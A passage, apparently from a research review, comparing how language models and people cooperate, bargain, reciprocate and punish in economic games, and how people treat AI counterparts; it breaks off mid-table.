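In Affonso's counts, Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-5 Nano's partners. If Opus 4.6 had kept the same rates of cooperating after a partner cooperated and after a partner defected, but its partners had cooperated only 31% of the time, it would have cooperated in about 32% of rounds after the first, instead of 68%. GPT-5 Nano would have stayed at about 2% even with Opus 4.6's partners. The two models behave differently, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how often their partners cooperated.

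The same applies when comparing models from one developer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, cooperated 39.8% of the time overall, with conditional rates of 68.5% and 5.1%. If it had faced Opus 4.6's partners, those rates would have led it to cooperate in about 51% of later rounds instead of 37%, closing almost half the gap between the two models.

### Six kinds of reply

Affonso sorted the models into six types using thresholds for the two conditional rates.

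| Type | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Above 60% | Below 10% | 10, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
| Grudge-holder | Above 60% | Below 3% | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Moderate reciprocator | At least 40%, but misses a strict limit | Less than after cooperation | 6, including GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1 |
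| Weak reciprocator | 20–40% | Less than after cooperation | GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5.3 |
| Unconditional defector | Below 20% | Below 10% | GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anti-reciprocator | Less than after defection | More than after cooperation | Llama 3.3 70B |

None of the 25 models cooperated unconditionally. The highest rate of cooperation after the other player defected was 24.1%, for Ministral 14B, and 21 models fell into one of the four types that cooperate more after the other player cooperates. Strong altruism would lead a player to cooperate with defectors too, so it is a poor general explanation of the high cooperation rates.

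The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is less informative. A grudge-holder keeps defecting after its partner has gone back to cooperating, which lowers its cooperation rate after cooperation. But the threshold for grudge-holders uses the cooperation rate after defection. A perfect tit-for-tat player never cooperates right after a defection, so it would count as a grudge-holder even though it forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again. GPT-4.1 also meets the threshold, cooperating 72.2% of the time after cooperation and 1.5% after defection, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

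The oddest case is Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% after its partner defected. This gives a partner little reason to cooperate. With the payoffs above, always cooperating against a player with these rates would earn about 0.4 points a round, while always defecting would earn about 1.9. Against a player with Opus 4.6's rates, always cooperating would earn about 2.8 and always defecting about 1.2.

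Affonso notes that no equilibrium strategy or known rule of thumb produces Llama's pattern, and leaves open whether the pattern comes from contrarian reasoning or is a side effect of training. Like Llama, the moderate altruist described earlier favours defectors over cooperators, but it would cooperate with defectors consistently, while Llama did so less than a quarter of the time.

The pattern could also come from combining different games. Suppose Llama cooperated more in games where its partners usually defected, and less in games where they usually cooperated. It would then appear to reward defection overall, even if its partner's last move didn't affect its choices within each game. In one of the ten games, players decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded, so it makes sense to do the opposite of what they expect others to do. Separate rates for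 each game would help settle this.

### The first round and the last

The next table compares the two conditional rates with the cooperation rates in the first and last rounds for seven of Affonso's models. All figures are percentages of choices that were cooperative.

| Model | Round one | After cooperation | After defection | Round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
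| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The models treated an unknown partner about as well as, or better than, one that had just cooperated. Models that returned cooperation also tended to offer it first, and the rest rarely did so.

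Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro behave similarly in round one but very differently by round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in at least 54% of games in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in all 61 games in the tenth. This pattern is close to a selfish player's best plan against tit-for-tat. Affonso compares it to a 1982 model by Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player builds a reputation for cooperation and exploits it at the end. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation in round one therefore looks more strategic than altruistic.

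Opus 4.6 cooperated in 55.6% of games in round nine and 56.9% in round ten, so the approaching end made almost no difference. People cooperate in about 10–20% of final rounds in similar games. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 values cooperation for its own sake, but adds that the model may not apply backward induction to these decisions.

Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation in the final round was probably mostly a reply to partners who had just cooperated, much as a responder returns cooperation in a one-shot sequential game. A model with its two conditional rates would cooperate that often in round ten if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine. Replying this way fits reciprocity, but it would also fit inequity aversion if the model expected those partners to cooperate again.

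Players also have no future rounds to consider when they play a game only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each told to maximise its own points, on a prisoner's dilemma, a Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game in which both players choose at the same time. In single games, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half of the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode about 80% of the time.

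The same models cooperated far more when the games were repeated. After each round there was an 80% chance of another with the same partner, and models could see the last three rounds. In the trust game, where each player gets 4 points if both defect and 10 if both cooperate, the average payoff rose from 4.6 in single games to 9.3 in repeated ones. Since the instruction to maximise points was the same, much of the change must come from the prospect of further rounds.

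Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated on its first move in every one of Affonso's repeated games, but it was among the models that almost always defected in *CoopEval*'s single games. The instruction to maximise its own points may explain part of the difference. Still, anyone judging only by its first moves in repeated games would badly overestimate how much it cooperates with a partner it will never meet again.

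Changing the chance of another round with the same partner had no clear effect on cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues found average payoffs of 1.86, 1.77 and 1.84 points when that chance was 70%, 80% and 90%. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points and mutual defection gave each 1. Self-interest doesn't predict a change in this range, so the result isn't a sign that the models ignored the future. A player who defects alone gains 1 extra point in that round. If the partner then defects forever, the player loses 1 point in every later round, so cooperating earns at least as many points on average whenever the chance of another round is at least one half.

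### Replying to the partner or repeating oneself

The two conditional rates don't account for the player's own last move, so habit can look like reciprocity. Suppose a model always repeats its previous choice and its partner plays tit-for-tat. If the model starts by cooperating, both players cooperate in every round, and if it starts by defecting, both defect from the second round on. Over many games, the model would seem to return both cooperation and defection, even though it ignores its partner's moves.

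Affonso's scripted opponents reduce this problem because some always cooperated or always defected. The most capable Anthropic models cooperated every time with the partner that always cooperated and much less often with the one that always defected, so they were at least partly responding to their partners.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) separated the two influences directly in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Five models each played 2,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, in five languages and with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. A round can end in four ways, so each player has four probabilities of cooperating in the next round, one for each outcome. The first letter in each label is the player's own last move and the second is its partner's. For example, p(CD) is the probability of cooperating after the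 player cooperated and its partner defected.

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move, averaged over both of the player's own moves:

reciprocity = ½ × [p(CC) − p(CD) + p(DC) − p(DD)]

Persistence is the effect of the player's own last move, averaged over both of the partner's moves:

persistence = ½ × [p(CC) − p(DC) + p(CD) − p(DD)]

A tit-for-tat player scores 1 for reciprocity and 0 for persistence. A player who always repeats its own last move scores 0 and 1.

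Han and colleagues warn that researchers often use p(CD) − p(DC) to measure reciprocity. It looks suitable because it compares the two cases in which the players' moves differed. But subtracting the first formula from the second cancels p(CC) and p(DD) and leaves

persistence − reciprocity = p(CD) − p(DC)

The common measure therefore mixes reciprocity with persistence. Suppose a model cooperates with probability 0.9 after CC, 0.6 after CD, 0.3 after DC and 0.1 after DD, where the first letter is the model's own last move. The model cooperates more if its partner cooperated, whatever its own last move was. Its reciprocity is 0.25 and its persistence is 0.55. But the common measure is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which makes it look as though the model rewards defection.

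All five models followed their own last move more than their partner's.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 |

Four of the five still showed some reciprocity. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two effects were nearly equal.

A model can show high persistence without copying its last move. Han and colleagues told half of the players that they were cooperative and half that they were selfish, and the estimates appear to combine the two groups. A player with a fixed inclination to cooperate will tend to make the same choice in consecutive rounds, even if its previous choice has no effect on the next one.

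This could explain most of Qwen's score. Qwen cooperated 7.2% of the time when told it was cooperative and 79.8% when told it was selfish. If each player had cooperated at random at one of those two rates, the combined data would show a persistence of about 0.54, compared with the 0.75 that Han and colleagues found. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two instructions changed cooperation by about 21 percentage points. That would produce a persistence of about 0.05, which is roughly the whole difference between its two scores. Calculating the effects separately for each instruction would show how much persistence remains.

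Qwen's reversed reaction to the instructions may come from the story in the prompt, which describes two suspects under interrogation. Han and colleagues suggest that the model may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the authorities instead of the other suspect.

Their results also show that a model's first move can depend on the scale of the payoffs in the prompt. Multiplying every payoff by the same number changes neither the incentives nor any equilibrium, and in round one the model has no history to react to. Yet Grok's rate of cooperation in round one varied by up to 76 percentage points across scales, and Claude Haiku 4.5's by up to 18. An evaluator who used a single scale could easily mistake this effect for a stable willingness to cooperate first.

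### Partners who change

Changing partners between rounds removes much of the selfish reason to return cooperation. In a 100-round experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022), participants cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when their partners changed.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) compared these results with those of five small open models. In the fixed condition, the researchers gave each model the history of its games with the same partner. In the other condition, they told it that its opponent would change and gave it no history with that opponent.

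Most of the models did not show the drop in cooperation that people show when their partners change. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round with both fixed and changing partners. Gemma 7B cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87% with both. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi Mini rising from 28% to 50%.

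This could be unconditional cooperation or a tendency to repeat the same answer. The cooperative choice was always "Blue", which the prompt listed before "Yellow". Gao and Raffo don't report swapping the two, so a model biased towards the first option or the letter B would have looked perfectly cooperative. Each condition also seems to have only one 100-round run per model, which makes Phi's rise hard to interpret.

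Changing partners reduced cooperation among the mostly larger models in Tewolde and colleagues' *CoopEval*, even though each model could see how its new partner had behaved in recent rounds. With a fixed partner, average payoffs rose 59% of the way from the level where everyone defects to the level where everyone cooperates. With changing partners, they rose 32% of the way, and this fell to 23% when models could also see how their partner's previous partners had behaved.

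Several models defected before they had anything to reply to. With changing partners, every model except the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash defected 50–100% of the time in the first round, either by free-riding in the public goods game or by undercutting the other player in the Traveler's Dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did so even when they knew they would keep the same partner.

When partners changed, models also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Simple reciprocity would predict the opposite. But when a partner had just defected, models defected in return 80–100% of the time.

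The model may have cooperated less with recent cooperators because, by round three, it had lost points to someone else and become more cautious with everyone. A partner without a history appears only in round one, before the model has met a defector. An experimenter could test this explanation by introducing a partner with no history in a later round, or by showing the model a cooperative record before its first move. Expecting fewer remaining rounds can't easily explain the lower cooperation, because the chance of another round was always 80%, so a player could expect four more on average after any round.

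## What happens when the other side is a person?

So far, the models have mostly faced other models, scripted programs or nobody. A person may offer an AI less than they would offer another person, or refuse terms from it that they would accept from a person. The model's results, both when it moves first and when it responds, then depend on people's attitudes to AI as well as on its own behaviour.

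In March 2026, Fu and colleagues had 78 people at the University of Osaka play ten rounds of the three-stage game described earlier. Self-interested players of this game would agree at once on 84 points for player 1 and 16 for player 2. One group of 26 bargained with one another, and two groups of 26 bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Positions changed at random between rounds, and each person was paid for one randomly chosen round.

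In one of the AI groups, nobody received the points that the model won. In the other, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what the model had earned against someone else, instead of their own earnings. A point conceded to the model could therefore become another participant's money. The instructions didn't state this explicitly, but 24 of the 26 said afterwards that they had known.

GPT-5.4's prompt contained the rules, a statement that the other player was human, and an instruction to earn as many points as possible. The model received the earlier offers in the current round but nothing from previous rounds, so it could not learn about its opponents across rounds.

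### An opening offer of 40

GPT-5.4 opened 260 rounds and offered 40 points in 253 of them. People offered one another 41.7 on average. Forty is also the most a responder could gain by refusing, because keeping all 100 points at stage two would be worth only 40 after discounting.

Fu and colleagues separately asked the model for 260 opening offers with reasons. About 75% of the offers were 40, and another 10% were the theoretical 16. The reasons were mostly about the loss from delay and how to make acceptance attractive, and rarely about fairness. One typical answer was that a responder should accept anything from 17 points up, because winning all 100 at stage three would be worth only 16. That is the right threshold for a self-interested responder, but the argument skips stage two, when the responder makes the offer. The stated reasons may also not reflect how the model chose its offers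 in the experiment, since asking for reasons made offers of 40 less common.

### Refusing 24 points to get 16

As responder, GPT-5.4 accepted 84% of people's opening offers. It refused 41 and made counteroffers that gave the person an average of 58 points in one group and 59 in the other. A counteroffer of 58 leaves the model with 42, which is worth 16.8 after discounting. In 40 of the 41 cases, the counteroffer would have given the model less than the offer it had refused.

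The counteroffers themselves were close to the 60 that theory predicts at stage two. The costly step was refusing in the first place.

To find out which offers the model would refuse, Fu and colleagues gave it every possible opening offer from 0 to 100 and repeated each one 100 times. When it refused, it usually proposed 60 points for the other player, leaving itself 40 points, worth 16. The last column of the table shows what it would lose by refusing if the other player accepted that counteroffer.

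| Opening offer | How often GPT-5.4 accepted | Points lost by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 8 |
| 30 | 62% | 14 |
| 34 | 84% | 18 |
| 38 | 98% | 22 |

Either inequity aversion or reciprocity could explain this pattern, as with the people who made such counteroffers. A responder who accepts 24 ends up 52 points behind. If it refuses and the other player accepts a counteroffer of 60, the discounted payoffs are 16 and 36, so it is only 20 behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, refusing is better if 16 − 20α is greater than 24 − 52α, so α must be above 0.25. For an offer of 30, α must be above 0.7, and for 38, above 5.5.

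GPT-5.4 may also have forgotten to discount the 40 points it planned to keep. It would then have compared each offer with the full 40, which roughly fits the fact that it accepted almost everything from about 39 upwards. But it would also have refused every lower offer, and it accepted most offers of 30. Whatever the cause, it often refused offers that, by its own reasoning as an opener, a responder should accept. GPT-4o, by contrast, named $1 as its minimum, though in an ultimatum game without counteroffers.

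### How people treated the model

The table shows how people behaved in the three groups and what they earned in points.

| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4 with a human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Acceptance of offers below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Average payoff as player 1 | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
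| Average payoff as player 2 | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| Player 1's share of both payoffs | 57.5% | 62.4% | 61.5% |

People who moved first offered the model 3.5 points less than they offered a person, and this did not change significantly when another participant could receive the model's earnings. People who responded accepted unequal offers from the model about as often as from a person, but almost always accepted them when another participant could receive the model's earnings. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first mover's strong bargaining position left little room for generosity, whereas a responder who refused an offer could directly cost another participant money.

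The beneficiary rule also halved the chance that a participant's own points would count, which reduced what they could expect to lose by refusing. They refused less anyway, so self-interest is an unlikely explanation. The effect is less certain than it appears in the simplest test, which treats each person's roughly five decisions as if different people had made them. The effect still appears, though less strongly, in a regression that accounts for this.

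People earned about 13 points more as player 1 than as player 2 against another person, and about 20 more against the model. Both differences also include the effects of player 1's patience and last word.

As people gained experience, they lowered their opening offers by about one point a round. In the last five rounds, responders were more likely to refuse an unequal offer from a person than from GPT-5.4. Participants also reported less anger and disappointment when they bargained with the model, and fewer said they had retaliated against unfair offers.

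When two people bargained and the responder refused the opening offer, 11 of 15 rounds ended without a deal, compared with 5 of 62 rounds involving the model. Low counteroffers may explain part of the difference. People who refused another person's offer then offered that person 27 points on average, less than half of what GPT-5.4 offered in the same position.

These results come from one model, one short prompt and one pair of discount factors. The model almost always offered 40, so the experiment shows little about how people would treat a very low offer from an AI. Because the prompt always described the opponent as human, the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.4 treats people differently from other AIs. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI distribute the pie?*, vary the type of opponent for models in both positions of the ultimatum game, and report that behaviour differs between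 models.

### When only the label changes

People may have offered GPT-5.4 less because it was an AI or because they had learned how it behaved. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, excluded the second possibility from their experiment by using no AI. Their 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision, and nobody knew their own label.

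When players labelled human faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, their opening proposals gave 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled AI favoured the "human" almost as much. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round, mostly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined rather than because others left them out.

Some groups read that the AI was acting for a human, and others read that it was autonomous. The earnings gap was almost the same, at £0.148 a round when the AI was described as acting for a human and £0.160 when it was described as autonomous, although there may still be a small difference. This matches the Osaka result for opening offers, where people also weren't more generous when a human benefited.

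*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an older and larger experiment that measured how people behaved both as first movers and as responders. In it, 2,905 people played five games, sometimes against an early version of ChatGPT that made decisions for another participant. As first movers in an ultimatum game over 10 units, people offered 4.53 when ChatGPT would reply and 4.81 when a person would. As responders, they demanded at least 4.17 from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a person. When they didn't know which they faced, they behaved much as they did towards people.

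Other experiments have produced conflicting results about responders. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) used a 21-round ultimatum game and found that people rejected disadvantageous offers more often when they came from an AI. *Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues) found that people generally treated algorithms and humans alike, both as proposers and as responders, but were more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings went to a human. The evidence that people make less generous opening offers to an AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they judge its offers by a different standard.

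An AI that makes the first offer may also set a stronger anchor than a person would. Fu and colleagues describe scenario experiments by Shen and Jin in which consumers made counteroffers closer to the offer they received when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, because they thought the algorithm was better informed. When prices are uncertain, this could offset some of the disadvantage of being an AI.

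### Trust and cooperation

In the trust game that Dvorak and colleagues used, the first mover could send 2 units, which became 6, and the responder could return any part of the 6. People sent the money to another person 74% of the time, but only 62% of the time when ChatGPT would decide how much to return. Their caution made sense, because ChatGPT often sent money as the first mover but returned little as the responder.

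When people moved second, they returned 2.55 units if a person had chosen to trust them and 2.35 if ChatGPT had. The money sent was the same and another participant stood to gain in both cases, so people seem to have reacted to who made the choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 49% of the time with ChatGPT and 56% with a person, although ChatGPT always cooperated.

Conversation may remove this disadvantage. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 or another person, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat before each game, and 85% with a chat before every round. When they could chat before every round with a human partner, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less than with the AI, but the difference was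 no longer clear in the last three games. No group played with a human partner and no chat, so the experiment can't show whether people treated a silent AI worse than a silent person.

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. Its play resembled tit-for-tat, but it punished defection for longer than people did.

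Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies best described the human players. With a chat before every round, 40% of people played tit-for-tat against a human and none did against the AI. Unconditional cooperation described 15% of those who faced a human and 40% of those who faced the AI.

This doesn't mean that people were more altruistic towards the AI. Someone whose partner never defects has no opportunity to retaliate, so conditional and unconditional cooperation look almost the same. Self-interest could also explain the cooperation. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points a round and mutual defection 17, while a player who defected alone got 37. Against a partner who would never forgive a defection, always cooperating earns an average of 150 points a game and always defecting earns 105.

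### What people want an AI to do for them

How people treat an AI doesn't show how they think an AI should act on someone's behalf. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked about this directly by having participants rate how socially appropriate each possible decision was, from −1 to 1. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought others considered appropriate, not just their own opinion.

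In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate different ways of dividing £10 were in a dictator game. They rated an equal split the most appropriate, whether a person or an AI acting for that person made the decision. But they rated every division that gave the recipient £7 or less as less appropriate when the AI made it. Their ratings were 0.21 lower for a gift of £4 and 0.20 lower for an equal split, so they seem to have objected partly to an AI making the decision at all. They objected more when the division favoured the AI's side than when it was generous.

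In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated refusals in an ultimatum game. They considered it about as appropriate for an AI to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to refuse it. An assistant that accepts $1 out of $100 is therefore accepting an offer that people would allow it to refuse.

Participants also judged it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from an AI than one from a person, but more appropriate to refuse an offer of more than half the money when it came from an AI. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike an AI being too generous at the expense of the person it represents. People may not follow this norm in practice, since Borthakur and colleagues found that they rejected advantageous offers more often from a human than from an AI.

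Many people are nevertheless willing to let an AI move first for them. When Dvorak and colleagues let participants delegate decisions to ChatGPT, participants delegated 38% of decisions if the other side would know and 41% if it wouldn't. They delegated the first move in the trust game most often, 51% of the time if the other side would know and 55% if it wouldn't.

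## What do the differences say about the norms a model has learned?

An assistant that offers half of a sum but would accept $1 may be generous, afraid of refusal, reluctant to disagree or bad at planning. Each of these explanations predicts how the assistant would act both when it moves first and when it responds, so its behaviour in one position can count against an explanation that fits its behaviour in the other.

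| Explanation | When the model moves first | When it responds |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Gives without hope of return, and more when each dollar is worth more to the other side | Accepts any offer |
| Reciprocity | Depends on what it expects | Rewards kind moves and punishes unkind ones |
| Inequity aversion | Never offers more than half | Refuses offers that leave it far behind |
| Forecasting the reply | Offers more if the other side can refuse | No effect at the last move |
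| Role script ("sellers ask high") | Follows the role | Follows the role in the same way |
| Readiness to agree | Offers whatever will surely be accepted | Accepts almost anything and rarely punishes |
| Errors in looking ahead | Misjudges what later moves are worth | Errs only if more moves follow |
| Chat format | Falls back on a stock opening | Adapts more closely to the other side |

The last row is a hypothesis without direct evidence so far.

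### Generous offers

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models how much they would offer as first mover and the lowest share they would accept as responder, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The table shows the answers as percentages of the sum, averaged over all sums and types of opponent.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
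| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Inequity aversion can't explain offers above half, because they cost the first mover money and leave it with less than the responder. Altruism could explain them only if the model valued the other side's money more than its own, and a model with that preference would accept any offer as responder. Mistral offered 62% as first mover but demanded 47% as responder, so neither motive explains its behavior in both positions.

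The models mostly explained generous offers as a way to avoid rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9 to ensure they got something. That is a poor way to maximise earnings, because offering $5 would earn more on average if the responder accepted it more than one time in five. In the revised summary of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that these seemingly altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection. They also warn that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show how it arrived at an offer.

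A model might overestimate that risk if it expected others to be as demanding as it is. This could apply to Mistral, but probably not to Llama 3.2. According to the fitted estimates, when Llama played for itself against another AI over $10, it offered about 68% and would have accepted as little as about 23%.

Comparing a model's offers when the other player can and can't refuse tests whether it forecasts that player's response, without relying on its stated reasons. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, using ten models and five sums and asking for 150 answers in each condition. Only five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, generally offered more when the other player could refuse. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators, which fear of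 refusal can't explain because the recipient can't refuse a dictator's offer.

Altruism also poorly explains how giving varies between games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 gave away 48.8% of its points as dictator. In a prisoner's dilemma where the partner received two points for each one given, it gave points in only 3 of 100 games. Like Llama-3.1-8B in the trust game, it gave less where each gift did more good, the opposite of what altruism predicts. An inequity-averse player might behave this way if it expected its partner to give nothing.

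### Replies to unkindness

The conditional cooperation rates in repeated games are consistent with reciprocity, though habit and inequity aversion can produce similar rates. Punishment is another test because the punisher gives something up. Li and Shirado told each model that it had given its partner 50 points, which the experimenters doubled, and that the partner had given nothing back. The model then had 50 points and the partner 200. It could give up 6 points to take 30 away from the partner. In a second game, the model was a bystander with 100 points and learned that one participant had gained 30 points by taking 50 from another. It had the same option to punish.

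GPT-4o punished in 13 of 100 games as the victim and in 98 of 100 as the bystander. Someone driven by reciprocity should retaliate for harm to themselves at least as often as they punish harm to others. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion predicts the same. In their model, the victim punishes if α, the aversion to being behind, is above 0.25. The bystander needs an α between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on its aversion to being ahead, so anyone who punishes as a bystander should also punish as a victim.

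If GPT-4o were just generally agreeable, it would not have punished in either game. It may instead have learned to stand up for others but not for itself, which would also fit its willingness to accept very little in ultimatum games. The wording may also explain the difference, since the bystander read that someone "took" points, while the victim read that the partner "didn't give" any. Not all assistants behave this way. Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time in both games, and DeepSeek-V3 punished 90 times in one and 95 in the other.

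When models can both reward and punish, they reward more often than they punish. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each player could join a group whose members could pay one token to give another member one token or take three away. In the human experiment they based the game on, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. GPT-4o never punished, and none of the nine models or settings exceeded 0.88 punishments per reward. This fits a readiness to agree, or reciprocity that repays kindness more readily than unkindness.

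A model's expectations of others may affect how it repays them. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's reciprocity in a trust game can be partly predicted from estimates of how trustworthy it expects people to be. People show a similar link between what they expect and what they do, so reciprocity and forecasting need not be competing explanations.

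### Scripts, planning and the chat format

A role script such as "sellers ask high" would affect a model's prices whether it opened or responded. Dictator and ultimatum games have no buyers or sellers, but they can show whether a model changes its offer when it acts for someone else. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that, with $10 to divide and an AI opponent, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of the sum when deciding for itself and about 20% when advising a person. The game was the same in both cases, and the model was the first mover. A preference about how to divide money would explain this change only if it included some loyalty to the person being advised.

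Errors in looking ahead should matter most for first movers and for responders who can make a counteroffer. GPT-5.4 made such an error in its stated reasoning when it ignored the second stage of a three-stage game. But a responder to an ultimatum only has to compare the offer with getting nothing, so poor planning can't explain why Mistral demanded nearly half.

Poor planning can be mistaken for selfishness, and partial planning for kindness. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated preferences and decision errors together. Their model of a player assigns weights to its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and an environmental outcome. It then allows the player to discount the future, plan only one step ahead, repeat earlier choices or choose at random. The probability of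 choosing an action is

P = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(full) + ω × P(one)] + ε/n

where P(full) is the probability of that action when the player considers all remaining rounds, and P(one) is the probability when it considers only the current round. The player plans one step ahead with probability ω, chooses at random with probability ε, and has n possible actions.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a selfish player facing a tit-for-tat partner cooperates until the last round if it plans ahead, but defects if it considers only the current round. With ω = 0.3 and no other errors, it cooperates about 70% of the time before the last round without caring about its partner. Abels and colleagues predicted three models' choices in new situations better when they allowed for such errors than when they assumed perfect planning.

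The chat format could make assistants negotiate differently in the two positions because they learn mostly from conversations in which a user writes first. Responding to an offer resembles those conversations more than making one without any cue from the other side does. A model might therefore open with a standard number, such as half, and focus more on the other side's terms when it responds.

The experiments so far can't establish what the differences say about the norms a model has learned. Even an opening offer is a reply in the chat, because the experimenter's instructions come first. When experimenters ask a responder for the lowest offer it would accept, the responder, like the first mover, has no offer to reply to.

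### Changing a model from the inside

Zhang and colleagues looked for the internal activity behind how much Llama-3.1-8B gives as dictator. They gave the model two prompts that differed in one word, calling it either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. On average it gave 49.1% under the first prompt and 22.1% under the second. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components called features, and selected 2,048 features (0.024% of the total) that consistently distinguished the two prompts across several wordings.

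Next they ran the generous prompt, but replaced the activity of 328 of these features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. These 328 tend to be more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning. The average gift fell by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the difference between the prompts. Replacing a similar number of features that were more active in simple judgement tasks reduced the gift by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of unclassified features reduced it by 0.6.

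To test other games, Zhang and colleagues combined the two classified groups of features into a single direction from selfish to generous activity. They added or subtracted this direction while the model answered a neutral prompt. In the trust game, the average amount first movers sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% when they added it and fell to 2.8% when they subtracted it.

The effect also carried over to both positions in the ultimatum game, where adding the direction raised the model's offers and the minimum it would accept, and subtracting it lowered both. Altruism would raise offers but lower the minimum, since a responder who cares about the other side has less reason to refuse a low offer. The direction therefore seems closer to a standard of equal division than to altruism, because a model can apply such a standard both to the offers it makes and to the offers it receives.

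The result could also reflect a preference for certain numbers. Some features made words such as "split", "50" and "middle" more likely, while others promoted "zero" or "lowest". Zhang and colleagues checked that the same intervention barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles. But each puzzle has one right answer, so the model could still prefer middle numbers when it is free to choose any number. They also didn't test the responder in the trust game, so we can't tell much from the result about whether the model repays kindness.

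### Thinking before answering

Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models with and without step-by-step reasoning, asking each model 100 times per game. The table shows the average gift as a percentage of the points available and the percentage of games in which the model cooperated.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Dictator gift | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
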